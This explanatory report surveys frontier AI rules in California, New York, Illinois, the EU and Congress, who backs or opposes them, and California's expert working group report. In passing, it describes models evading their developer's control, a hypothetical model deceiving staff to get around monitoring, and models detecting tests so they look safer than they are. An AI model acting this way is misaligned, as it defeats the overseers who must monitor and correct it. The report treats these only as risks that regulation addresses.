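# Transparency, Evaluation and Liability Rules for Frontier AI: Who Supports Them, Who Opposes Them, and Why

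## What rules are proposed for frontier AI, and who argues over them?

Frontier AI regulation consists of laws and bills aimed at the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed such laws, and the European Union had begun to enforce its own. The US Congress had passed none of the several bills before it. Most of the dispute concerns three measures: making developers publish their safety practices, having outsiders test the models or audit the companies, and making developers pay when a model causes harm.

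### Frontier models and the companies that train them

The three state laws share their core definitions. A *foundation model* is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. It counts as a *frontier model* if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the first of these laws, includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning in that total, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

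Computing power is a crude measure of what a model can do, but a company can estimate how much it will use before training starts. California's legislators seem to have cared about this. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and it must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this.

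The rules also separate companies by size. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about a new model and report serious incidents, while large ones have heavier duties.

The legislators explained this focus in the act's findings. They feared that advanced systems built without enough care could help hackers or biological attackers, or escape human control, and they wanted early warning of such dangers without imposing costs on smaller firms. They also noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The lighter treatment of smaller companies is provisional, since the legislators acknowledged that these companies' models may pose catastrophic risks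 later and may then need separate legislation.

The harm these laws target is narrow. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in one incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
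- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A biased hiring tool falls outside this definition, and so does a chatbot that harms one teenager, however often either thing happens.

A *critical safety incident* is an event that a developer must report to the state. Three of the four kinds involve actual harm: harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, death or injury after someone steals or tampers with the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its output), and death or injury after a loss of control. The fourth kind, which does not require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic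 risk.

### Three measures that act at different times

Disclosure rules are meant to inform outsiders. California's law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a *safety framework*, their written procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. By the time a new frontier model is released, its developer must also publish a *transparency report* describing the model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and of any part outside evaluators played in them. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. The law does not require officials to approve a model before release.

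Evaluations are checks made before harm occurs, and they take two forms. In a *pre-deployment evaluation*, testers look for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards in a model before its release. A *third-party audit* examines the company instead, with an outside body judging whether the developer follows its safety framework or the law, so a developer could pass one and fail the other. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires yearly audits of large frontier developers but doesn't require outside testing of models before release.

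A federal draft published in June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have gone further on audits. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, every six months large developers would have had to hire a licensed *independent verification organization*, a private body that judges whether the developer complies and whether its precautions are adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, would have handled oversight. CAISI already works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

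Liability rules determine who pays for harm after it happens, though a developer that expects to pay may act differently beforehand. Under *negligence*, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, while under *strict liability* the developer pays however careful it was. *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session*, a list by the bill tracker LegiPlex, includes A8833, which proposes strict liability for certain injuries. Liability can be linked to transparency and evaluation rules through a *safe harbor*, which protects a company from lawsuits or penalties if it meets set conditions, such as passing an audit.

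The fines in the disclosure laws are separate from liability to victims. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for failures such as a missing report or a breach of the developer's own framework. These fines don't compensate anyone for an injury. The act gives private citizens no new right to sue, but it preserves their existing rights, so a victim can still bring an ordinary claim for damages.

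### Who takes part

A few developers have the most at stake. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that the June draft would have covered. These companies would bear the costs of compliance, but they could also gain from a single predictable rulebook or from a rule that burdens a rival more, so a company's support for a bill deserves as much scrutiny as its opposition.

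Developers disagree about which duties should be compulsory and which government should impose them. Joint statements can hide these disagreements. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump, but it consists largely of voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), it is unclear how much oversight the companies would accept.

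Developers of open models publish the weights, so anyone can download, alter and run the model. Under the state laws, posting the weights counts as deployment, because the definition includes making a model available for modification or copying. Since the developer can't recall the copies, a duty to withdraw a dangerous model, or to pay for harm that others cause with it, affects these companies differently from those that keep the weights on their own servers.

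Trade associations such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress lobby for many technology companies at once, so a member can benefit from a position without stating it publicly. Investors such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz own stakes in AI companies, so they have an interest in how much the rules will cost. But business opinion varies, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reporting, liability rules and government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

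Safety organisations also differ widely in their aims. Encode and the Secure AI Project work on legislation and helped sponsor California's law. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, which would presumably increase its own influence. A newer group, Irreplaceable, wants to halt frontier development, and the Associated Press reports that it began a seven-figure campaign in early December 2026.

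Civil-rights groups, consumer groups and labour unions often start from harms that the catastrophic-risk definition leaves out, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and loss of work. Many existing protections against those harms are in state law, so these groups have a large stake in *preemption*, the overriding of state law by federal law. The June draft would have preempted, for three years, state laws on how companies develop models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Labour unions and consumer advocates rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times.

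Academics act as both advisers and advocates. California's legislature credited an expert working group on frontier models with sound principles for policy. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has compared the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. Employees of AI companies may know of a danger before anyone outside does, so California and Illinois protect staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation.

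Governments take part in the argument themselves. The Trump administration has largely favoured voluntary safeguards. When Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed his state's law, he blamed federal inaction on politicians beholden to interests that profit from an unregulated industry, the Daily Herald reported. Congress doesn't divide neatly by party. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan wrote the June draft together. Industry and campaigners don't always disagree either. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports the view of Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, that both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and third-party auditing.

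### Where they put their positions on record

Much of the evidence about who wants which rules comes from documents that groups submit or publish themselves. Public comments respond to a draft that can still be changed. Obernolte and Trahan, for example, invited comments before introducing their bill. Open letters show what individuals will publicly support, sometimes against their employer's position. Company blueprints are policy papers describing the rules a developer wants or would accept. They provide useful detail, but they are also lobbying documents.

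In California, legislative staff write committee analyses of a bill as it moves through the legislature. These name the groups behind the bill and usually those that have registered for or against it. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an analysis of SB 53, lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sources, meaning its outside sponsors.

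In these records, a group that registers "support if amended" likes the bill's aim but withholds full support until the bill's author makes particular changes. A group that registers "oppose unless amended" is against the current bill but would drop its opposition if it got the changes it asked for. Groups that drop their opposition often become neutral, so they shouldn't be counted as supporters. A plain "oppose" can also mislead, because it doesn't show why the group objects. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group criticised the June draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A trade association might oppose a similar text for doing too much.

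Each position also refers to a particular version of a bill. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) preserves an earlier text of California's bill that would have required annual outside audits from 2030. Legislators removed that clause, so a letter about the earlier text may address a requirement that never became law. In Illinois, amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The changes clarified who may act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information.

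### The law in December 2026

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The National Law Review gives its effective date as 1 January 2026, with some provisions following a year later. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the original text, so descriptions of the 2025 version are unreliable guides to the current law.

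Illinois followed with an act signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* gives an effective date of 1 January 2027, but the act delays its safety framework and audit requirements until 2028. It sets no later date for transparency reports or incident reports, so these appear to start in 2027. That is slightly odd, because a large developer's transparency report must summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois won't require until 2028.

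The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models", with extra duties for those offering the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the dates when these duties apply. An amendment of July 2026 postponed part of the Act, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the delay applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. The amendment also widened the powers of the AI Office, which supervises the model providers.

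The June federal draft was split into 11 bills. The one on frontier safety, the FRONTIER Act, reached the House on 23 July 2026. Lau and colleagues cite a report that Trahan was reworking it in November and might proceed without Obernolte. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and take control in January 2027, but the Associated Press found no consensus yet on what a final law would contain. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, says the federal proposals are not yet law.

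| Jurisdiction | Law | Status in December 2026 | Source for the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | In force since 1 January 2026 | National Law Review |
| New York | RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
| Illinois | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | Takes effect 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and annual audits from 1 January 2028 | LegiScan; Illinois General Assembly |
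| European Union | AI Act, duties for general-purpose AI models | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement, including fines, since 2 August 2026; models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 | European Commission |
| United States (federal) | None | FRONTIER Act pending in the House | Saxena; Tam |

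## What did California's expert report recommend, and what did commenters say?

California's law grew out of Governor Newsom's September 2024 veto of SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down and submit to outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. According to a July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Newsom agreed that the state couldn't wait for a disaster before acting. But he wanted any rules to rest on an empirical study of where the technology was heading, and he asked three academics to provide one.

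### How the working group proceeded

The three were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Li, Cuéllar and Chayes (2024) promised a draft in early 2025, a chance for anyone to comment, and a final report by the summer. They kept to that timetable, publishing the draft on 18 March 2025 and the final version on 17 June.

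*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists 24 expert reviewers of the draft, 11 of them from Stanford or Berkeley. None gave a frontier developer as an affiliation. The reviewers include Yoshua Bengio, who has warned of extreme risks from AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about it.

The public then had until 8 April to comment through an online form with five optional questions. The working group received more than 60 submissions, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. It had promised not to identify respondents, so the final report summarises their views without names. The report also uses words such as "several" and "many" instead of counts and leaves out most of the praise, so readers can't tell how common an objection was. However, some respondents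 published their own comments, which show what each of them asked for.

The working group took no position on any bill. It also left out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental harm from data centres because, it said, Newsom had asked about frontier models. He had an economic interest in the answer as well as a safety one. In the press release for the draft, *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025), he spoke of maintaining the state's "economic dominance".

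### Lessons from tobacco, energy and the internet

Bommasani and colleagues start from a dilemma that Bengio and other experts described in an international report on AI safety. Rules based on thin evidence may prove useless, but if governments wait for better evidence, it may be too late to prevent the harm. The working group proposed starting with rules that produce evidence, under the motto "trust but verify". Developers know their own models best, so lawmakers should draw on that knowledge, but outsiders need a way to check what developers tell them.

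The report also takes a broad view of what counts as evidence. It notes that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. Because frontier AI has a short record, the report relies partly on simulations and partly on the history of other industries.

Tobacco is the report's clearest case. By the 1950s researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer, and a 1954 study found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. The manufacturers' own research confirmed the danger, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal regulation, in 1966, required one mild warning on each packet, which the companies had lobbied for. Weak federal rules also overrode tougher state efforts. Lawsuits eventually exposed what the companies knew, and a 1998 settlement required them to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

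The energy industry behaved similarly. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas, and ExxonMobil's researchers later forecast global warming well while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that independent risk assessment could have given officials this evidence in time to act, and could have rewarded the more responsible companies.

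The working group also uses the history of the internet, where concealment was not the main problem, to argue for building safety in early. Engineers designed the internet for a small community of trusted users. In 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a self-copying program that infected between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day. The government prosecuted him, but policymakers didn't fix the underlying weaknesses, which became much harder to remove once the network was commercial.

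Some commenters found the tobacco and fossil-fuel comparisons unfair. They said AI companies are more cooperative than tobacco and fossil-fuel companies were, because they publish safety reports, release model weights and invite outsiders to test their systems by attacking them. The writers kept both comparisons. They said they were not attributing the same motives to AI developers, and that only time would show whether the developers' promises led to real accountability.

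This reply seems reasonable because the comparison depends more on companies' incentives than on their motives. A company that knows more than anyone else about its product's dangers, and profits from selling it, has a reason to be selective about what it discloses. Companies can also cut back on what they disclose voluntarily. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties nonprofit, cited press reports that Google was releasing new Gemini models faster than the safety reports it had promised to publish with them.

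But the two cases support outside assessment less strongly than the working group suggests, because verification helps only if someone acts on the results. Independent studies of smoking existed in the 1950s, yet cigarette companies held off serious regulation for years. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, similarly argue that climate science has been reasonably clear for decades, but that this knowledge alone did not change fossil-fuel companies' incentives.

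Other commenters complained that the cases were mostly policy successes. The report includes three short examples of rules that worked, on pesticides, building codes and seat belts. The US required seat belts in new cars from 1968, and cars remained useful and affordable, although 65% of Americans still opposed mandatory seat belt laws in a 1984 poll. The revision added more on rewards and penalties and on conflicts between state and federal law, but no case of a rule that cost a lot and achieved little, which would have been a harder test of the report's argument.

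### Who should check the models

The case for third-party assessment is that a developer can learn only so much alone. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish independent outsiders from a developer's own staff and paid contractors. Thousands of outsiders are willing to look for flaws, far more than any company employs for that work. They come from more varied places and professions, so they may notice problems that a developer's team would miss, and they have no commercial tie to the company whose model they are judging.

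This describes a large group of independent researchers better than an audit firm. An auditor that a developer hires has a contract with that developer, so under the report's own distinction it looks more like a second party. Safety groups nevertheless took the report as support for audits. Encode (2025), which had sponsored SB 1047, welcomed third-party auditing and whistleblower protection as key provisions of that bill, which Newsom had vetoed. The Assembly's privacy committee also said it was implementing the working group's recommendations when it added yearly audits to SB 53, a requirement that legislators later removed.

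The working group recommended steps to help outside testers. Developers often forbid safety research in their terms of service, so the report favours legal protection for researchers who do it in the public interest. When a developer reports that outsiders tested a model before release, it should state how much time and access they had, who paid them and what they were free to disclose. Testers also need a way to warn other companies, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

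Commenters objected that the evaluation industry is immature, lacking agreed standards and a developed science of measurement, and that evaluators struggle to get access to models. The working group largely agreed, describing current techniques as "nascent and ad hoc". This is a strong objection to any rule that would pass or fail a model on a single test score, but a much weaker one to giving more people access to models, because evaluation methods are unlikely to improve if only developers can try them.

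CDT wanted the working group to go further. Independent experts can't check a risk rating such as "low" or "medium" on its own, so CDT wanted developers to publish enough scientific detail for them to repeat the tests. It cited the research group Epoch AI, which ran a mathematics benchmark on OpenAI's o3-mini and got substantially different results from OpenAI's. CDT also wanted developers to explain how they decide that a model is safe enough to release, and to update their reports at regular intervals, since small changes to a model can add up to a considerably different one.

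CDT mainly criticized the draft for leaving out third-party assessments made before release, and asked the working group to consider how to persuade developers to give qualified evaluators early access. The final version doesn't really answer this. Its closest thing to an incentive is a suggestion that developers who test sufficiently before release and publish a summary could be excused from some incident reporting. The report also doesn't propose regular updates. It does discuss, as CDT asked, the risk that courts will strike down disclosure rules as compelled speech under the First Amendment, though CDT's letter may not have been the reason.

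The Greenlining Institute (2025), which works for communities of color, called third-party assessment essential but insufficient. It wanted the people a system will affect to help design it and to help decide whether it should be used at all. A tool for care workers, for instance, would need input from the workers and the people they look after. The working group had praised diversity among testers but didn't extend the idea to design.

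ACT | The App Association, a trade group for small software companies, raised a different concern in its *Comments of ACT* (2025). Brian Scarpelli and Chapin Gregor wrote that the draft might focus too much on training data, because knowing what went into a model does not show how well it will do a particular job. They preferred testing in the intended setting, with trade secrets protected. Parts of the letter refer to "the agency" and to medical product sponsors, so it may have begun as a comment on healthcare rules. The argument makes more sense for healthcare than for a general-purpose model, which has no single intended setting.

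Employees can also check a company from the inside. In *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025) wanted protection for whistleblowers who reveal a danger to the public even if no one has broken a law or company policy. They were staff of the Institute for Law & AI but weren't writing on its behalf. The final report invites lawmakers to consider protection that covers more than illegal acts. The revision also added a discussion of protecting people who aren't employees, such as contractors.

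### Which incidents to report

Testing before release won't reveal everything, so the working group also proposed that the government collect reports of harm from models already in use. Aviation, vaccine and cybersecurity authorities run similar reporting systems. Lawmakers have to decide which events count, what a report must contain, who has to file one and who gets to see it.

Bommasani and colleagues advise starting with a small, clearly defined set of harms, because some earlier reporting systems in other fields collected so many trivial reports that important ones were lost. Officials could widen the criteria as they learned from the reports. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. The July 2025 version of SB 53 had a similar structure, requiring reports from large developers and giving the public a way to submit their own.

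The advice to define incidents narrowly conflicts somewhat with one advantage the California report claims for incident reporting, which is that it can reveal dangers nobody anticipated. A narrow definition will tend to exclude those dangers. The report proposes that the agency review incident reports often and revise the definition, which could work if the agency has the staff and the legal power to do it. The report also acknowledges that many people fail to report incidents even where the law requires it, so it suggests incentives such as the limited immunity that US aviation authorities offer.

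Several commenters complained that the draft didn't define "adverse event", "incident" or "harm". Others worried about how hard a statewide database would be to run and what it would cost companies. The writers responded by stressing that reporting should start with a narrow scope and by warning that people may tire of reporting the same event to several bodies. They still didn't provide a definition that a legislature could copy, so SB 53 had to define the incidents itself. The final law covers four narrow kinds of critical safety incident.

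The Greenlining Institute's letter gives a hypothetical example of what such a narrow start can miss, in which a Black woman gets harmful advice from a mental-health chatbot. A developer would learn little from her report alone, but a state agency that gathered many such reports might discover that the training data lacked relevant material. A system limited to catastrophic events would never receive them. In *California's AI Working Group Report is good*, the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, asked why reporting should wait for something to go wrong, and suggested random checks of AI systems in use. Random checks would also find problems that people fail to report, although someone would have to pay for them.

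### Which models to cover

The working group had doubts about training compute, the measure that most AI laws use to decide which models they cover. Its advantages are that it is known early and that the companies that run data centres may be able to confirm the figure. But it is an uncertain guide to danger. Better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less compute, and a developer can also train a small model on the output of a large one. Newer models gain much of their skill from extra computation while they answer a question, which a training total leaves out. The total also doesn't show how many people will use the model or for what.

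The alternatives also have problems. Tests of dangerous abilities are closer to what lawmakers care about, but they can't be run until the model exists. The number of users is unknown until after release, which is too late for duties that apply during training. Company size can mislead too, since the Chinese developer DeepSeek had relatively few staff when it built an influential model. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that if lawmakers use compute at all, it should be an easy first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. They point to the EU, where regulators can also consider a model's test results and number of users.

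Some commenters called compute thresholds useful and necessary, and others wanted the working group to reject them more firmly, but everyone who raised the subject acknowledged serious flaws. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argued for keeping the thresholds because the models that use the most compute are usually the most capable, and because a developer can't easily disguise a tenfold difference in compute. They would combine compute with tests of what a model can do.

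They were more worried that a threshold would go out of date. SB 1047 had allowed its definitions to be updated only for inflation, so they proposed scheduled reviews. They also proposed a clause stating the law's purpose, which would stop an agency from applying a law about extreme risks to ordinary chatbots. The final report argued more strongly against relying on compute alone and put more emphasis on updating thresholds.

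Legislators followed only part of this advice. SB 53 defines frontier models by training compute, with no second test of capability or reach. It then identifies large developers by revenue, although the working group had cautioned against generic measures of company size. However, the committee added the revenue threshold to spare start-ups, which the report accepts as a reason for such an exemption. The report's influence is clearest in the law's yearly review of definitions, where the tests of advance notice and outside verification both come from the report's criteria for a good threshold.

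### Whether California should act at all

The AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* questioned the need for new rules. The alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, promotes open models, so its members would gain from lighter duties on those who release such models. The alliance argued that existing laws cover many uses of AI and that further rules would add to the confusion. It also wanted the report to present open development as a solution to society's concerns about AI, not just as a matter of transparency.

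The alliance's more interesting argument was that each company should manage the risks it is best placed to understand. A model can do little harm when it summarises a restaurant menu but could do a lot when it summarises a patient's symptoms, and the developer can't supervise both uses. This argument is persuasive for mistakes in ordinary use, but less so for the risks that SB 53 addresses. If a model can give expert help with a biological weapon, the person using it may not want to reduce the danger, and only the developer could have limited that ability beforehand.

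The final version gives more space to open models and acknowledges their benefits for research and competition, but it doesn't recommend exempting them. It also makes a stronger case for acting. Some commenters had said that the draft lagged behind events, and the final version adds evidence from the months since. Anthropic had put extra safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that they were necessary. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Models could often detect that they were being tested, which might make them look safer in a test than they are in use.

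The working group responded less fully to doubts about the state's competence. Some commenters mentioned California's past trouble with digital policy and its lack of technical staff, and a few doubted that meaningful oversight was possible. The working group listed this issue among topics outside its remit, but suggested that states could draw on the expertise of federal AI bodies for standard risk evaluations. Incident reports and adjustable thresholds both depend on officials who understand what they are reading. The report cites an estimate that puts the cost of running the federal system of compulsory cyber-incident reports in the billions of dollars over ten years.

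The draft was general enough to please people who agreed that the state should act but disagreed about what should follow. CalMatters (2025) quoted Megan Stokes of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, praising its care to avoid duplicating existing law. Koji Flynn-Do of the Secure AI Project thought it offered something to both sides. Jonathan Mehta Stein of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy thought its advice to the state was mostly to wait and see, and feared that this would slow bills aimed at known harms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had supported SB 1047, called the draft progress but wanted specific proposals.

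Anthropic also welcomed the draft, and said that many of its recommendations matched what it and other frontier companies already did. It wanted the government to require companies, in a "light-touch way", to publish a safety policy, even if each company could decide entirely what its policy said. Anthropic's support is less surprising given that such a rule would require little change from it while binding competitors that published less, though this doesn't make the rule a bad one.

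Agreement on general principles ended when legislators turned them into duties. According to the committee analysis, by July 2025 the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53, and the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups opposed it unless amended.

### What the report leaves out about liability

The report has sections on disclosure, incident reporting and thresholds, but none on who should pay for harm. It mostly treats lawsuits as what happens when better rules are missing. Its examples are the tobacco settlement, which came decades too late, and the Morris worm, after which the courts had to improvise. The report adds that developers with verified safety practices could reduce their exposure to lawsuits, and briefly mentions that insurance might give companies a reason to be careful.

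Commenters with different interests raised liability anyway. The Transparency Coalition wanted product liability for AI models, and ACT wanted responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to reduce a risk. Fathom, which had sponsored a bill for private certification of AI companies, proposed giving certified developers a defence against negligence claims. Weil and Arnold complained of the report's "minimal discussion" of liability and warned against shielding developers this way.

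Weil and Arnold supplied replacement wording for two sentences, one on insurance and one on the lesson of fossil fuels, but the final report kept both as drafted. It did clarify that the legal protection it favours is for outside researchers, and that proposals to protect developers are a separate matter. It also seems less critical of judges than the draft was. Fathom's letter quotes a line from the draft about the "non-expert application of laws" that would follow if more AI cases reached the courts. The final version drops that line and allows the courts "an appropriate role".

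## Should developers have to publish their safety plans and test results?

The working group argued for disclosure in general terms, and SB 53 turned the idea into specific duties. Developers still choose their own safety measures. The law mostly requires them to describe those measures truthfully and follow them.

### What developers publish and what they file in confidence

The law's text in AGORA lists ten topics that a large frontier developer's safety framework must cover. The developer has to explain how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does to reduce the danger, and how it reviews that decision and those measures before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. Other topics include the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased weights from theft, and the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The law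 sets no minimum standard for any of these topics, so a developer could presumably cover the use of outside assessors by stating that it uses none.

The developer must review its framework at least once a year. It can weaken its commitments, but within 30 days of any material change it must publish the new version and a justification.

Every new or substantially modified model needs a transparency report with seven basic facts, such as its release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers also add risk summaries, but these don't have to include the tests themselves or enough detail for someone else to repeat them. A developer can put all of this information in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a model.

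Two kinds of information go to California's Office of Emergency Services instead of the public. Large developers send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office also receives reports of critical safety incidents. The public can't obtain either kind of document through a records request. From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report on incidents, but with the details anonymised and combined, so readers may not learn which companies were involved.

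A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. It can amend its first report as it learns more.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Developers can be penalized for missing documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements and breaches of their own frameworks. A false statement isn't penalized if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

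### The same model at two companies

Suppose a company trains a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations, and it and its affiliates had $100 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It is a frontier developer, but not a large one. It must publish the seven basic facts when it releases the model. If it discovers on 1 March that the model has been deceiving staff to get around monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, it must tell the state by 16 March. It doesn't have to write a safety framework or publish a risk assessment, but it would have to do both if its revenue were $600 million.

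| Duty | $100 million in revenue | $600 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risks | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same |
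| Protect safety staff who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Maximum civil penalty under the disclosure rules | None | $1 million per violation |

The last row shows a weakness in the law. The smaller company must report the deception, but the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so the attorney general can't use it to fine the company for staying silent. For the larger company, the maximum fine per violation is about 0.17% of its revenue. That seems too small to deter a company from hiding something commercially important, although a lawsuit by the state would also damage its reputation.

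The revenue test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company that first passes $500 million during 2026 doesn't take on the heavier duties until January 2027, even if it released its most dangerous model in summer 2026.

### Who supported the bill and who opposed it

The bill had many supporters besides its three sponsors. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis of 11 September 2025, in CalMatters' record of the bill, lists more than 50 organisations in favour, including labour unions, children's advocates, AI safety groups and the University of California. Anthropic was the only frontier developer among them. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Stuart Russell said that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops.

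Anthropic announced its support on 8 September, in the last week of the legislative session. Anthropic (2025) argued that competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, and that a legal duty would hold them all to the same standard. It would have preferred a federal law but didn't want to wait for one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the company already did this kind of testing and disclosure while growing quickly. He had found SB 1047 too rigid because its precise tests might soon have become outdated.

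Anthropic also asked for things the bill lacked, including more detail about tests and safeguards, and powers for regulators to update the rules. Those would have placed new demands on Anthropic itself.

Five business groups, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, still opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet opposed it unless it was amended, and explained their position in a joint letter. They welcomed recent changes but wanted the bill to cover risky models whatever the size of the developer. They also wanted more protection for confidential information, no special whistleblower rules for AI companies, and at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty.

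The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the 5 September amendments. The list may therefore overstate opposition to the final text, except for the joint letter, which discusses those amendments. Most of the lobbying against SB 53 seems to have been fairly quiet. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, opponents had attacked SB 1047 loudly in public but mostly took their complaints about its successor to Wiener's office.

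OpenAI, Google and Meta are on neither list. In August 2025, however, OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI, or had signed the EU's code of practice for AI. OpenAI had signed the code, so the proposal would have excused it from separate state requirements. The final law contains a much narrower version. The Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of California's, but only if the federal rules are at least as strict.

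OpenAI and others also appear to have had input into the bill's September amendments, according to a Politico report that KQED links to. OpenAI supported the law only after Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Google and Meta had both voluntarily committed to test their models for safety, as Wiener's office pointed out, but neither registered a position on the bill, which would make such commitments binding.

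### What the opponents won

The committee listed more than a dozen ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. These are the main ones:

| Subject | Earlier version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
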